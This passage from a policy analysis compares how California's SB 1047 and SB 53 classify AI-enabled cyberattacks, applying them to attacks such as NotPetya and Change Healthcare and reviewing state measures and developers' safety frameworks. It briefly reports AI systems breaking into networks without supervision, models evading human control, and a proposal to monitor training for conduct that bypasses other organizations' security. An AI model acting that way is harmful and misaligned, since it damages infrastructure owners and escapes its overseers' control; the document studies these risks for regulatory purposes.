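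In September, Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois called the attack a "warning shot" and warned of danger to "the essential systems that keep our society running", which is close to SB 1047's idea of critical infrastructure. But in their joint letter they asked the companies to agree on a pace for developing AI, with independent checks, which they described as an addition to government action. KTVU's account of the letter does not mention a change to SB 53's definition.

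OpenAI proposed a more specific change. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls SB 53 a law that OpenAI had opposed, but Engadget dates the opposition to 2024, when the bill would have been SB 1047.

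The proposal would address a break-in long before it caused $1 billion in damage. It would do much less about the attacks that SB 53 stopped covering in September 2025. Criminals normally get access to a model after its release, not while its developer is training it. An attacker can also shut down a power grid without compromising any confidential information, although most attacks on a grid would probably compromise some.

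Other critics have focused on the duties in SB 53 rather than the kinds of attack it covers. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to check whether developers keep their promises, no minimum standard for those promises and no emergency powers. The paper describes the cyber coverage as "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks" and does not object to the limit to autonomous activity, although it notes that several companies have found people using their models for offensive cyberattacks, many of which would fall outside that description.

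SB 53 would apply to criminals using AI to hack a bank only if the attack caused enough harm and the model either did the hacking with almost no supervision or evaded control. San Francisco Public Press says the technology industry's lobbying weakened SB 53, and describes it as a law to prevent "accidents, cybercrimes and other catastrophic outcomes." A reader could easily take that description to include bank hacks that don't meet these conditions.

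Supporters of a narrow trigger can point out that the word "assist" in the July draft covered much ordinary software work. A model that can carry out a huge attack by itself is rarer and easier to test for. In their September letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies also asked for a "brightline threshold" in the whistleblower rules, to set clear limits on what employees could report. The autonomy condition is not a clear threshold, given the arguments over the word "meaningful", but it excludes many routine cases.

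SB 53 also has a looser causation requirement than New York's RAISE Act had when the legislature passed it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that under the New York bill, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. SB 53 requires only a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will materially contribute to the harm, so an unlikely attack can still count as a catastrophic risk.

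Another possible defense is that ordinary criminal law already covers people who attack a power company, while nobody can prosecute a model. A special law for developers might then concentrate on attacks with no human in charge. This is less convincing because many attackers are beyond the reach of Californian courts, in countries that will not extradite them. The same reasoning would apply to people who make chemical weapons, yet SB 53 requires large developers to address the help that models give them.

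A better compromise would have been to keep human-directed attacks but require substantial help from the model. The Legislature could have borrowed SB 1047's "precise instructions" language or SB 53's own "expert-level assistance" standard for weapons. Either would have excluded attacks in which the model only fixed a bug or translated a ransom note. Large developers can still include human-directed attacks in their frameworks, but SB 53's definition does not require them to.

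## How would well-known cyberattacks be classified under each text?

The cyberattacks on Colonial Pipeline (2021), Change Healthcare (2024) and Jaguar Land Rover (2025), and the NotPetya malware of 2017, all caused serious disruption, and there is some record of what each cost. Colonial Pipeline and NotPetya predate AI models of frontier size, and nobody has shown that such a model planned or ran the other two attacks. Classifying these attacks under SB 1047 and SB 53 therefore requires assuming that a model covered by both bills was involved.

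The table below classifies two hypothetical versions of each attack. In the first, people choose the target and carry out the attack using precise instructions from the model. In the second, the model breaks in, spreads and does the damage without human supervision. Both versions keep the real victims and losses, and assume that no exclusion applies, such as the one for public information. The deciding element is listed with each answer.

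| Attack | SB 1047 as enrolled, people directing | SB 1047 as enrolled, model alone | SB 53 as enacted, people directing | SB 53 as enacted, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline | Probably not (place of effect) | Probably not (amount) | No (autonomy) | Almost certainly not (amount) |
| NotPetya | Unclear (place of effect) | Yes (amount) | No (autonomy) | Probably (single incident) |
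| Change Healthcare | Arguable (target) | Yes (amount) | No (autonomy) | Arguable (amount) |
| Jaguar Land Rover | No (target) | Probably (amount) | No (autonomy) | Probably not (amount) |

SB 53 excludes every cyberattack that people direct, however large, because their control of the attack is meaningful human oversight. Under SB 1047, the classification depends on the victim and the financial losses. Casualties don't change the result for any of the four attacks, since no reliable count of deaths or injuries comes near either text's minimum.

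### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial's pipeline carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel from Texas to New Jersey and supplies almost half of the fuel used on the East Coast. On 7 May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide locked computers on the company's business network with ransomware. As far as anyone knows, the attack did not reach the pipeline's controls, but Colonial shut the whole line as a precaution and restarted it on 12 May. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and many filling stations in the Southeast ran out of fuel.

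The documented losses from the Colonial Pipeline attack are small given its fame. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered bitcoin worth about $2.3 million. Joseph Blount, then chief executive, told the *Wall Street Journal* that restoring the company's systems would cost tens of millions of dollars. No accepted estimate exists of what the fuel shortage cost drivers, airlines and fuel dealers.

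Colonial normally moves about 100 million gallons of fuel a day, so the shutdown held up about 500 million gallons. Those other losses would have to average about $1 per gallon to reach SB 1047's minimum of $500 million, and more than $2 to exceed SB 53's $1 billion. Gasoline cost about $3 a gallon at the time, and much of the delayed fuel was eventually delivered.

SB 1047 would probably have excluded the Colonial Pipeline attack, which people directed, regardless of how much damage it caused. A fuel pipeline is clearly critical infrastructure in the ordinary sense, but the bill's definition requires a debilitating effect in California, and Colonial does not supply California. For an attack on a pipeline that supplies Los Angeles, the classification would depend on the amount of damage.

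A developer could also have argued that the criminals attacked an office network and that the company chose to stop the pipeline. This argument is weaker because SB 1047's definition covered virtual systems as well as physical ones, and a pipeline company that cannot safely run its pipeline without its office computers depends on both.

If the model had acted alone, SB 1047's category for crimes by models could have applied, since it didn't limit the target or location of an attack. Extortion is a crime, and the ransom was a loss of property. But the category also required $500 million in damage, and the attack probably didn't cause that much. It falls even further short of SB 53's minimum, which counts only property damage or loss.

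### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 attackers sent malicious code to Ukrainian companies through the update system of M.E.Doc, a widely used accounting program. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. The code looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore victims' files. It disabled computers at Ukrainian banks, power companies, hospitals and ministries, and spread to multinationals such as the shipping line Maersk, the drug maker Merck and FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express.

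The usual estimate of the total damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. The government has not published a detailed calculation. Bossert also said that nobody had died.

Loss figures for individual companies are more reliable, though they also vary. Maersk expected to lose up to $300 million and FedEx about $400 million. *Wired* put Merck's losses at $870 million, but Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

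If people directed the attack, the main difficulty under SB 1047 is again where the effects would be felt. Ukraine's power companies and banks are infrastructure by any ordinary standard, but losing them would not debilitate California. Maersk is a better candidate, because NotPetya also closed its terminal at the Port of Los Angeles for several days. The Attorney General could have argued that California's economy depends on that terminal, or on Maersk's shipping network as a whole. Even if that argument had succeeded, Maersk's own loss was well below the bill's $500 million damage threshold.

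The state would have needed to count damage elsewhere to reach the minimum. It could have argued that NotPetya's release was one attack, and that the whole $10 billion counted because part of that attack hit critical infrastructure. The developer could have replied that the bill counted only damage from attacks on infrastructure, and that Merck's factories were not infrastructure for this purpose. The wording somewhat favors the developer, but the bill has no rule for a single piece of malware that hits both kinds of target. The developer could also have argued that instructions for hijacking an accounting program's updates were not instructions for attacking infrastructure.

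None of this affects the classification under SB 1047 if the model acts alone, because deliberately destroying other people's data is a crime and the damage exceeds $500 million by any plausible estimate.

Under SB 53, the result for a model acting alone depends mostly on whether NotPetya was a single incident. There is a strong case that it was, because one malicious program did all the damage and most victims lost their computers within hours. If a court treated each victim as a separate incident, only Merck among the three companies would have a claimed loss above $1 billion, and that claim included more than damaged computers.

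The property damage requirement is easier to meet here than in the other cases. NotPetya destroyed data, which should count as intangible property, and forced companies to rebuild thousands of machines. If more than $1 billion of the $10 billion was loss of this kind, the attack passes SB 53's minimum.

NotPetya also spread by itself, too fast for its makers to follow. But if people had written and released it using a model's instructions, the attack would not have been autonomous in SB 53's sense, because the model would only have answered questions.

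### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, owned by UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies, insurers and government programs. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told a Senate committee that criminals used stolen login details on 12 February 2024 to enter a remote access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). They copied data and, nine days later, locked Change's systems with ransomware. UnitedHealth cut its connections to Change's data centers to stop the malware from spreading, and Witty decided to pay the ransom.

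Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some small practices struggled to pay their staff. Witty's written testimony mentions no deaths or injuries. Delays in getting medicine or approval for treatment may still have harmed patients, but it would be very difficult to link each case to the outage across thousands of clinics and pharmacies.

The best figure for the loss is $3,090 million, the total effect of the attack in 2024 according to the company's own accounts (UnitedHealth Group, 2025). It is fairly precise, but it covers only UnitedHealth Group and leaves out the losses of hospitals, doctors and pharmacies.

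With people directing the attack, the classification under SB 1047 depends on whether Change was critical infrastructure. Witty told the senators that criminals increasingly target "critical infrastructure, including schools, government agencies and the health care sector". He was describing the whole sector, but the bill would have required that losing this particular network have a debilitating effect.

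Good evidence supports both sides. UnitedHealth Group lent care providers $9.033 billion during 2024 because of the attack, which suggests that many could not easily manage without Change. But Witty also testified that Change handled only about 6 percent of all payments and that the company moved work to competitors. By 7 March, about two weeks after the ransomware struck, 99 percent of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again.

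These figures are national, but the bill's definition concerned effects in California. The argument for calling Change critical infrastructure is stronger if Californian hospitals and pharmacies relied on it more than most, or had fewer alternatives. The quick recovery does not settle the question, because the definition concerned the effect of losing an asset, and UnitedHealth Group spent heavily to shorten the outage.

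If the model had acted alone, SB 1047 would have covered the attack whether or not Change counted as critical infrastructure. UnitedHealth Group's direct response costs, excluding lost revenue, were more than four times the $500 million minimum. The ransom and the locked systems would have met the separate requirement of some property damage or loss.

SB 53 is harder to apply because its $1 billion minimum counts only property. UnitedHealth Group's tables divide the total as follows.

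| Part of the 2024 total | Amount | Is it damage to property, or loss of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Response costs at Optum Insight, the division that includes Change | $1,296 million | Partly, to the extent that it paid for repairing or replacing systems |
| Response costs elsewhere in the group, mainly extra medical costs from accommodating care providers | $654 million | Doubtful |
| Response costs at the parent company, such as interest | $273 million | Doubtful |
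| Revenue lost to the disruption | $867 million | Doubtful |

Only the first row can pass $1 billion by itself, and by only $296 million. Witty mentions thousands of replaced laptops and a rebuilt data center network, which look like repairs to damaged property. The row may also include consultants, call centers and other help for customers. If those cost $296 million or more, the state would need to count something from the other rows, or the losses of other companies, to pass $1 billion.

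The stolen data might be a further loss, since SB 53 includes intangible property. Witty said the files could cover "a substantial proportion of people in America". But the criminals copied the data, and a company that still has its files has not lost them in the usual sense. Even if a court treated copying as a loss, it would have to put a dollar value on the records.

### Jaguar Land Rover

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British car maker, shut down its computer systems after a cyberattack in late August 2025. *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*, an article in Computer Weekly, links the attack to a loose group of hackers called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. JLR's British factories stopped for five weeks from 1 September, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The accounts of the attack report financial damage but no deaths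 or injuries.

The broadest loss estimate comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyberattacks by their cost. It put the cost to the British economy at about £1.9 billion, which teiss converts to $2.5 billion. Wells (2025) gives the Centre's modelled range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Even the low end is more than $2 billion at the same exchange rate.

The Centre's estimate covers much more than repairs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, it includes lost business, incident response, rebuilding computer systems and suppliers' lost business. More than 5,000 organizations suffered losses. The estimate dates from October, when the Centre did not expect a full recovery until January 2026. JLR (2026) later said that production had returned to normal by mid-November, though getting cars to buyers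 around the world took longer.

JLR itself reported a far smaller figure of £196 million ($258.5 million) in exceptional direct costs for the quarter that ended in September (Saha 2025, *JLR cyber-attack drags Tata Motors into the red*). According to DIGIT, this figure excludes lost sales and higher engineering costs, and JLR did not break it down.

The missing losses can't be worked out from JLR's profits, because its annual results don't separate the effect of the attack from other causes. JLR (2026) reported a profit of £14 million before tax and exceptional items, down from £2.5 billion the year before. It blamed American tariffs, competition in China and the planned end of older Jaguar models, as well as the attack.

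Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) is a weak candidate for critical infrastructure because it is a car maker, and it is based in Britain. The British government backed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, which shows the company's importance to Britain but not that California depended on it. So if the attackers had followed a model's instructions, neither the cyberattack category nor the catch-all would have applied, despite the $2.5 billion in losses.

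If a model had attacked JLR on its own, SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack. In AGORA's copy of the bill, the category for crimes by models requires some property damage or loss, but the $500 million minimum applies to "damage" of any kind. A court could therefore have found that the attack damaged JLR's computer systems and then counted the lost production toward the $500 million. Without the lost production, JLR's known direct costs would have been about half that amount.

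SB 53 doesn't allow this two-step argument, because its $1 billion minimum itself refers to property. JLR's direct costs are about a quarter of that amount, and some of the money may have been spent on advice and staff time rather than damaged systems. An attack that cost the British economy more than twice the minimum might therefore not count, even if no human had been in charge of it.

The JLR attack was a single incident, so its many victims would not be the problem. NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), from the trade body for British car dealers, reports the Centre's view that the attack targeted only JLR and that the harm spread through its suppliers.

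### Which indirect losses count?

If a model acting alone had carried out the Change Healthcare or JLR attack, the classification under SB 53 would depend on whether lost income counts as lost property, which is unsettled. The Attorney General could argue that a business owns its factory and its contracts, and that shutting the factory for five weeks deprives it of their use. SB 53 excludes losses in the value of shares but does not mention lost income. That could mean the Legislature intended to count other financial losses, or only that it wanted to remove one obvious source of dispute.

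Counting all missed sales as lost income would overstate the damage, because a company may make some of them later. JLR's revenue rose 51.4 percent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 as production recovered, and some of those buyers had presumably been waiting for their cars since the autumn. Some of the revenue that UnitedHealth Group lost after the Change attack went to competitors, so it was a loss to the company but not to the economy as a whole.

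Loans are easier to leave out, because a loan becomes a loss only if the borrower fails to repay it. UnitedHealth Group's loans to care providers show how badly the outage interrupted payments, but the providers had repaid $4,514 million, or half of what they borrowed, by the end of 2024. The British government's loan guarantee would likewise become a loss only if the borrower failed to repay.

Damage is harder to classify when it follows from the victim's own decision. Colonial stopped its pipeline, UnitedHealth Group cut off Change's data centers, and JLR (2025) says it initiated the production stoppages itself. Witty called UnitedHealth's shutdown "extremely disruptive" but right. Courts often hold wrongdoers responsible for the cost of a reasonable response to an emergency, and a company that disconnects infected computers is acting reasonably. The argument for holding the attacker responsible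 is weaker if a shutdown lasts much longer than safety requires, and experts could take months to decide when it stopped being necessary.

Neither text specifies how far down the supply chain to count losses. SB 1047's cyberattack category covered damage "resulting from" the attack, and SB 53 covers property damage or loss "arising from" the incident. Both phrases could include losses at a parts maker whose orders ended when JLR stopped production, and perhaps at a café near the factory that lost its customers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre could include suppliers because it was estimating the cost to the whole economy. A court deciding whether a developer had failed to report a catastrophe would need a basis for a cutoff, and for JLR the cutoff could change the total by hundreds of millions of dollars.

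## Which California measures still deal with AI threats to infrastructure?

The Legislature left critical infrastructure out of SB 53's definition of harm, but state agencies have been under orders to study AI threats to infrastructure since September 2023, five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Newsom and the Legislature have added to that work four times, each time assigning tasks to agencies rather than to AI developers.

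Much of the work falls to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), the part of OES that coordinates the state's cybersecurity efforts.

| Measure | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order N-12-23, September 2023 | Cal-CSIC and the State Threat Assessment Center, both in OES | Analyze threats from generative AI to energy infrastructure, and plan how to assess other infrastructure | March 2024 |
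| SB 896, September 2024 | OES | Analyze threats to all critical infrastructure "as appropriate" | None for the analysis; a summary every year |
| Newsom's signing message for SB 896 | OES | Repeat the energy assessment for water, then communications | Water within about a year, communications soon after |
| AB 979, October 2025 | Cal-CSIC | Write a playbook for sharing information between cybersecurity and AI organizations | 1 January 2027 |
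| Newsom's directive of August 2026 | State agencies, mainly Cal-CSIC | Use AI to defend state systems and infrastructure | None announced |

### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order N-12-23 is mostly about how the state should use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. Its second item required Cal-CSIC and the State Threat Assessment Center to analyze how the use of generative AI might threaten "critical energy infrastructure", including threats that could lead to mass casualties or environmental emergencies (State of California, *Executive order*). They also had to develop a strategy for assessing similar threats to other critical infrastructure, which the order does not define.

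The analysis covered loss of control as well as attacks. A criminal might use a model to break into a power company, but the company might also lose control of a model it uses to manage its own equipment. The agencies' recommendations had to cover ways of testing and monitoring systems for "unintended behavior" and keeping them under "effective human control". This suggests that Newsom was at least partly worried about loss of control, which SB 1047's cyberattack category did not cover.

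AI developers had no duties under this item. The agencies could consult industry experts, but the order did not require any company to answer their questions. The order's closing terms bar anyone from enforcing it against the state in court, so a missed deadline would have had no legal consequences.

### SB 896 and the veto-day instructions

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed Senator Bill Dodd's SB 896, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024) turns the executive order's one-time study into a continuing duty and extends it from energy to all critical infrastructure. OES must give its analysis to the governor and send the Legislature a "high-level summary" every year. OES can recommend "private actions", which could include changes by AI companies, but it cannot require them.

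The words "as appropriate" weaken the duty. OES could argue that they let it decide whether to do an analysis at all, which might leave nothing to summarize. The annual summary suggests a stricter reading, under which OES chooses the scope and timing of the analysis but has to produce one.

SB 896 defines artificial intelligence, generative AI and "person", but not critical infrastructure, although the Legislature approved a detailed definition in SB 1047 the same week. The Government Code already defines "critical infrastructure controls", but that definition covers only control systems. The omission matters less in SB 896 than it would have in SB 1047, because no company faces a penalty if OES misjudges which infrastructure is critical.

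The analysis also covers more than SB 1047's cyberattack category. It includes small models as well as frontier models and has no minimum amount of damage. If criminals used a free model to disable one rural water plant, OES could study the case under SB 896, but SB 1047 would not have covered it.

Newsom gave OES more specific instructions in his *SB 896 Signing Message* (2024). He wrote that OES had been working with frontier model companies to analyze risks to energy infrastructure, and had brought power providers together to share threats and security strategies. He told it to do the same risk assessment with water providers, and then with the communications sector. In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the Office of the Governor of California promised the water assessment "in the coming year" and the communications assessment "shortly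 after that".

The work with frontier companies is most relevant to SB 1047 because those companies know what their models can do. But neither document names the companies or describes what they gave OES, and no law required them to take part. Newsom chose water and communications, and that choice does not appear in the statute, so a later governor could tell OES to study other sectors first.

### What OES has published

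OES does not appear to have published its energy analysis, the recommendations the executive order called for, or any of the summaries due under SB 896. California's *Reports* web page for state studies of generative AI lists five documents. They include a general report on benefits and risks, two reports on the state workforce, and guidelines on vulnerable communities, but no analysis of infrastructure.

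OES may still have done the work. The executive order required the agencies to brief the governor in a classified session and to make recommendations public only "where appropriate". A summary sent to the Legislature can also be kept in a committee's files without appearing online. SB 896 was signed in September and took effect the following January, so at least one annual summary should exist by now.

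The most informative public document is Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025), a budget report sent to legislators that August. It mostly covers the year to June 2024. Cal-CSIC had revived the critical infrastructure subcommittee of a state cybersecurity task force, partly to work on the risk analysis for generative AI. Cal OES estimated that the analysis of generative AI threats it already had to do would require a 200 percent increase in output, tripling the work of a team that had issued 111 cyber advisories in the previous year and often worked beyond normal hours.

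The same report shows that, in practice, OES defines critical infrastructure by the 16 federal sectors. Cal-CSIC organizes its work around them, though it planned to concentrate on the four with the highest risk. Its work with the energy sector was well ahead of its work with the others. It met public energy utilities every month and had set up a laboratory for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. But the laboratory depended on older equipment from a single energy utility. OES wanted to extend the laboratory to water and communications, and was still building relationships with the water sector.

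By August 2026, Cal-CSIC was focusing its outreach on water. Jonathan Snow, the OES deputy director for homeland security, told an Assembly hearing that California has more than 1,300 water districts of very different sizes, according to CalMatters' transcript. His office was contacting them through the counties to find those that needed help. It also offered any organization in the state a free check of its internet-exposed systems. Snow did not mention a finished risk assessment for water or communications.

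### The playbook and the new defense program

Newsom approved AB 979, by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, four days after he signed SB 53. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 979* (2025) amends the law that governs Cal-CSIC. The amended section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the center to write a California AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook to help the cybersecurity and AI communities share information about threats. Snow said in August that Cal-CSIC was still developing the playbook.

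The playbook could help OES learn about dangerous models. For example, an AI company might use it to warn the state that criminals had found a new way to attack power grids. But a California Legislature analysis of the bill describes the sharing as voluntary, so a company can keep an embarrassing test result to itself.

The newest measure is the AI Cyber Defense Program, which Newsom announced on 10 August 2026. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026), Cal-CSIC will use AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents. The state will also give local governments and infrastructure operators more access to AI defenses, and every state agency will have an AI Cybersecurity Officer. Hernandez's *New California AI Cyber Defense Program* (2026) calls the directive an executive order, but the governor's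 release says only that he is "directing" agencies to act.

Newsom had pressing reasons to focus on defense. Three days earlier, a cyberattack had forced Suisun City to shut down its network, and the city council declared a local emergency. The Trump administration had also proposed cutting about $707 million from CISA, and federal funding had ended for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which monitors threats for state and local governments. Cal OES now pays for California public bodies to join that center, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Private power companies do not qualify.

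AI companies already supply some of the tools. At the August hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said the state's security operations center had used the company's standard models to find 40 vulnerabilities in a short time. John Lindsay of OpenAI said his company had offered several states, including California, up to $1 million in free use of its models for authorized security tests. This help gives state staff some practical experience with the models, but only with the versions and features that the companies choose to provide.

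### Does this work tell the state what a model can do?

The assessments under SB 896 start by examining the infrastructure. The Office of Emergency Services can find that a water district's pumps are reachable from the internet, or that several utilities use the same outdated controller. Such findings show where an attacker could get in, but not whether a particular AI model could find and exploit the weakness.

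Studying attacks after they happen may not answer this either. In July 2026 attackers broke into about 30 water systems in Minnesota. Guru told the August hearing that nobody knew of any AI use in the attacks and that the control equipment had been directly reachable from the internet. At the same hearing, Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal laboratory in California, cited an industry report that the adversary had used frontier models to study industrial control systems, write attack code and plan how to do the most damage. He may have meant earlier activity by the same group. But if experts can differ this much about a well-known attack, a damaged utility is unlikely to know which model helped its attackers, or how much.

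One of the AI company witnesses asked the state to support testing models on simulated versions of California's most critical networks, to find out before release whether a model posed a serious risk to them. Gleason's laboratory already does something similar for energy. One of its test beds measures how well models perform on energy systems and industrial control security, and how much they would help an attacker. Gleason said other infrastructure sectors don't get the same attention as energy. None of the five California measures requires tests like these.

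OES receives some information about particular models under SB 53, but that law's definition of catastrophic risk generally excludes cyberattacks that people direct. OES also learns from the companies' own announcements. Snow told the hearing that the recent break-ins by AI systems became known through voluntary disclosure, not because existing law required a report.

### How much of SB 1047's category does it replace?

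The agency measures require very little of developers. Suppose a company's new model can plan the takeover of a water treatment plant's controls. SB 1047 would have barred the company from releasing the model while an unreasonable risk of a critical harm remained. Under the agency measures, OES might learn about the model from the company, the press or a victim of an attack. It could then warn water districts and check their defenses, but these measures do not let it demand the company's test results or delay the release.

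For operators, the agencies' work is in some ways more useful than SB 1047 would have been. A firewall or a better password protects a water plant from attackers whether or not they use AI, and whichever model they use. That includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Gleason pointed out that once such a model is public, its developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. He said four of the five leading open-weight models came from Chinese laboratories, against which California would have struggled to enforce SB 1047.

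Defenses also help against attacks too small for either bill to cover. The Suisun City attack disrupted the city's emergency call system, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, but an attack on one small city is very unlikely to cause $500 million in damage.

Infrastructure is slow to repair. Gleason explained that updating industrial equipment can mean shutting off part of the grid, or sending someone to every substation and treatment plant with a USB stick. Operators can sometimes block an attack at the firewall instead, but only if they already know about it. A warning before a model's release would give them time to prepare, but none of the five measures requires a developer to provide one.

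## What have developers and the state done under SB 53 since January 2026?

Large AI developers have published safety frameworks to comply with SB 53, and some of their cyber commitments go further than the law. OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks cover human-directed attacks, which the autonomy condition excludes from the law's definition. The state's work under the law is mostly confidential, and its annual reports don't start until January 2027.

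### What the frameworks cover

On 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI (2026) announced its framework for the law and the European Union's AI rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber risk as the risk of enabling large, sophisticated attacks, "including on critical systems". Its examples include making attacks much easier for "malicious actors", so the category includes attacks directed by people.

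OpenAI sorts models into three cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives attackers no more help than public sources do, or offers "material technical assistance" with known methods. A Tier 2 model substantially increases what a small organization can do, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended "critical systems" without human intervention, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

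OpenAI does not define "critical systems", and the term may cover things other than critical infrastructure, such as a widely used operating system. The difference probably matters little when OpenAI tests a model, because a model that can break into well-defended systems can also break into a badly defended water plant.

OpenAI's tiers don't match SB 1047's cyberattack category. Suppose a model gives criminals precise instructions for shutting down a power company by a known method that an ordinary person could not easily look up. SB 1047 could have covered that attack if it did enough damage, but the model might be only in Tier 1, the lowest.

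xAI's (2026) framework of 30 June addresses cyberattacks by malicious actors, "including on systems of infrastructural or national security importance". xAI focuses on cases where models, "in concert with human actors", seriously disrupt computing systems and infrastructure. SB 53's cyber clause, by contrast, applies only when no human is meaningfully involved. xAI sets no numerical limit on cyber capability and relies instead on benchmarks, refusal training, filters and monitoring.

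The company's previous version used SB 1047's term, promising heightened safeguards against requests that risked "major cyber attacks on critical infrastructure" and giving such attacks a separate heading (xAI, 2025). But xAI judged its models less able than a professional human hacker, and for the time being relied on training and instructing the models to refuse such requests.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and describes it as covering "cyber offense", with a tiered system for judging what models can do. The description doesn't specify any targets or limit cyber offense to autonomous attacks.

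| Framework | Does the cyber wording name infrastructure? | Human-directed attacks | Legally required or voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | "Critical systems" | Covered | In a document for "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU |
| xAI, December 2025 | "Critical infrastructure" | Covered | In a document that claims to comply with SB 53 but covers more than catastrophic risk |
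| xAI, June 2026 | Systems of "infrastructural" importance | Covered | Refers to "applicable laws" without naming SB 53 |
| Anthropic, as the company summarizes it | No target named | Not excluded | In a document for SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" |

Google and Meta had safety policies before SB 53 took effect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists both among twelve developers with such policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes their thresholds as of that November. Google's thresholds covered models that gave people "uplift", meaning added ability to cause harm, or that caused harm autonomously. Meta's depended on whether a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta would stop developing a model that could, and would not release one that gave significant uplift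 but fell short of that threshold.

Both companies' general approaches therefore covered models helping human attackers. Google's cyber threshold, which Newsom's working group quoted in 2025, also covered help with attacks on any target. These policies were voluntary when the companies wrote them, and the 2025 descriptions do not show how either company now presents its cyber commitments under SB 53.

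### Why do companies cover attacks that the law leaves out?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that planning for cyberattacks typically begins with the worst outcomes, such as "destructive attacks on critical infrastructure". Developers can identify these outcomes partly by studying past cases like NotPetya. The guidance also recommends considering attackers of different abilities, from novices to state-backed groups. This method includes attacks that people direct, because people have directed nearly all past attacks.

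European rules probably matter more than SB 53 here. xAI takes its four main risk categories from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI uses the same four. Anthropic's announcement did not mention harmful manipulation, but its July 2026 summary of its commitments includes it, so its list also resembles the European one. The simplest explanation is that the companies wanted one set of documents for several governments.

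SB 53 does not require the extra coverage, although European law may. OpenAI's document uses "systemic risk" for both the Californian and the European categories and does not separate the cyber commitments that each jurisdiction requires, so it is hard to tell whether the extra coverage is voluntary or legally required. xAI was clearer in December, when it quoted SB 53's definition in a footnote and explained that its own scope was not limited to that definition.

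OpenAI also keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic keeps a separate Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies describe these policies as voluntary, at least where the policies go beyond the law. The voluntary policies do not always contain the stricter cyber rules. In Anthropic's July summary, the Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, while cyber offense is covered in the compliance framework.

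Some of the most practical protection for infrastructure comes from measures described in neither kind of document. Anthropic prohibits the use of its models to develop ransomware and restricts riskier work such as searching for software flaws. It has also given access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, to more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure, so they can check their own systems. These measures help against human-directed attacks, but SB 53 would not stop Anthropic from ending them unless they are also part of its compliance framework.

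### Can California enforce the extra commitments?

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and AGORA's copy of the act lists failure to do so as a ground for a civil penalty. A company's promises can therefore bind it to more than the act itself requires. For example, SB 53 doesn't ban the release of dangerous models, but OpenAI states that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. If OpenAI broke that promise for a risk within the statutory definition, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for the release.

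In its defense, a developer could argue that a promise about human-directed attacks is not legally part of its frontier AI framework, even if it appears in the same document. The act defines a framework as "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and most human-directed cyberattacks do not count as catastrophic risks.

The Attorney General could reply that the company chose what to publish as its framework. OpenAI calls the whole document its "Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of SB 53. Many safeguards, such as a filter that blocks malicious code, also protect against both an unsupervised agent and a gang that checks every step. A company that failed to install such a filter would therefore have broken a protocol for catastrophic risk. The developer's defense is stronger for a commitment that concerns only human-directed attacks, such as a test of how well novices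 can follow a model's hacking advice.

SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about complying with their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to run the novice test could violate this rule if the test counts as part of its framework. If it does not, the company might still be liable under other laws against deceptive business practices, because SB 53 leaves existing duties and remedies in place.

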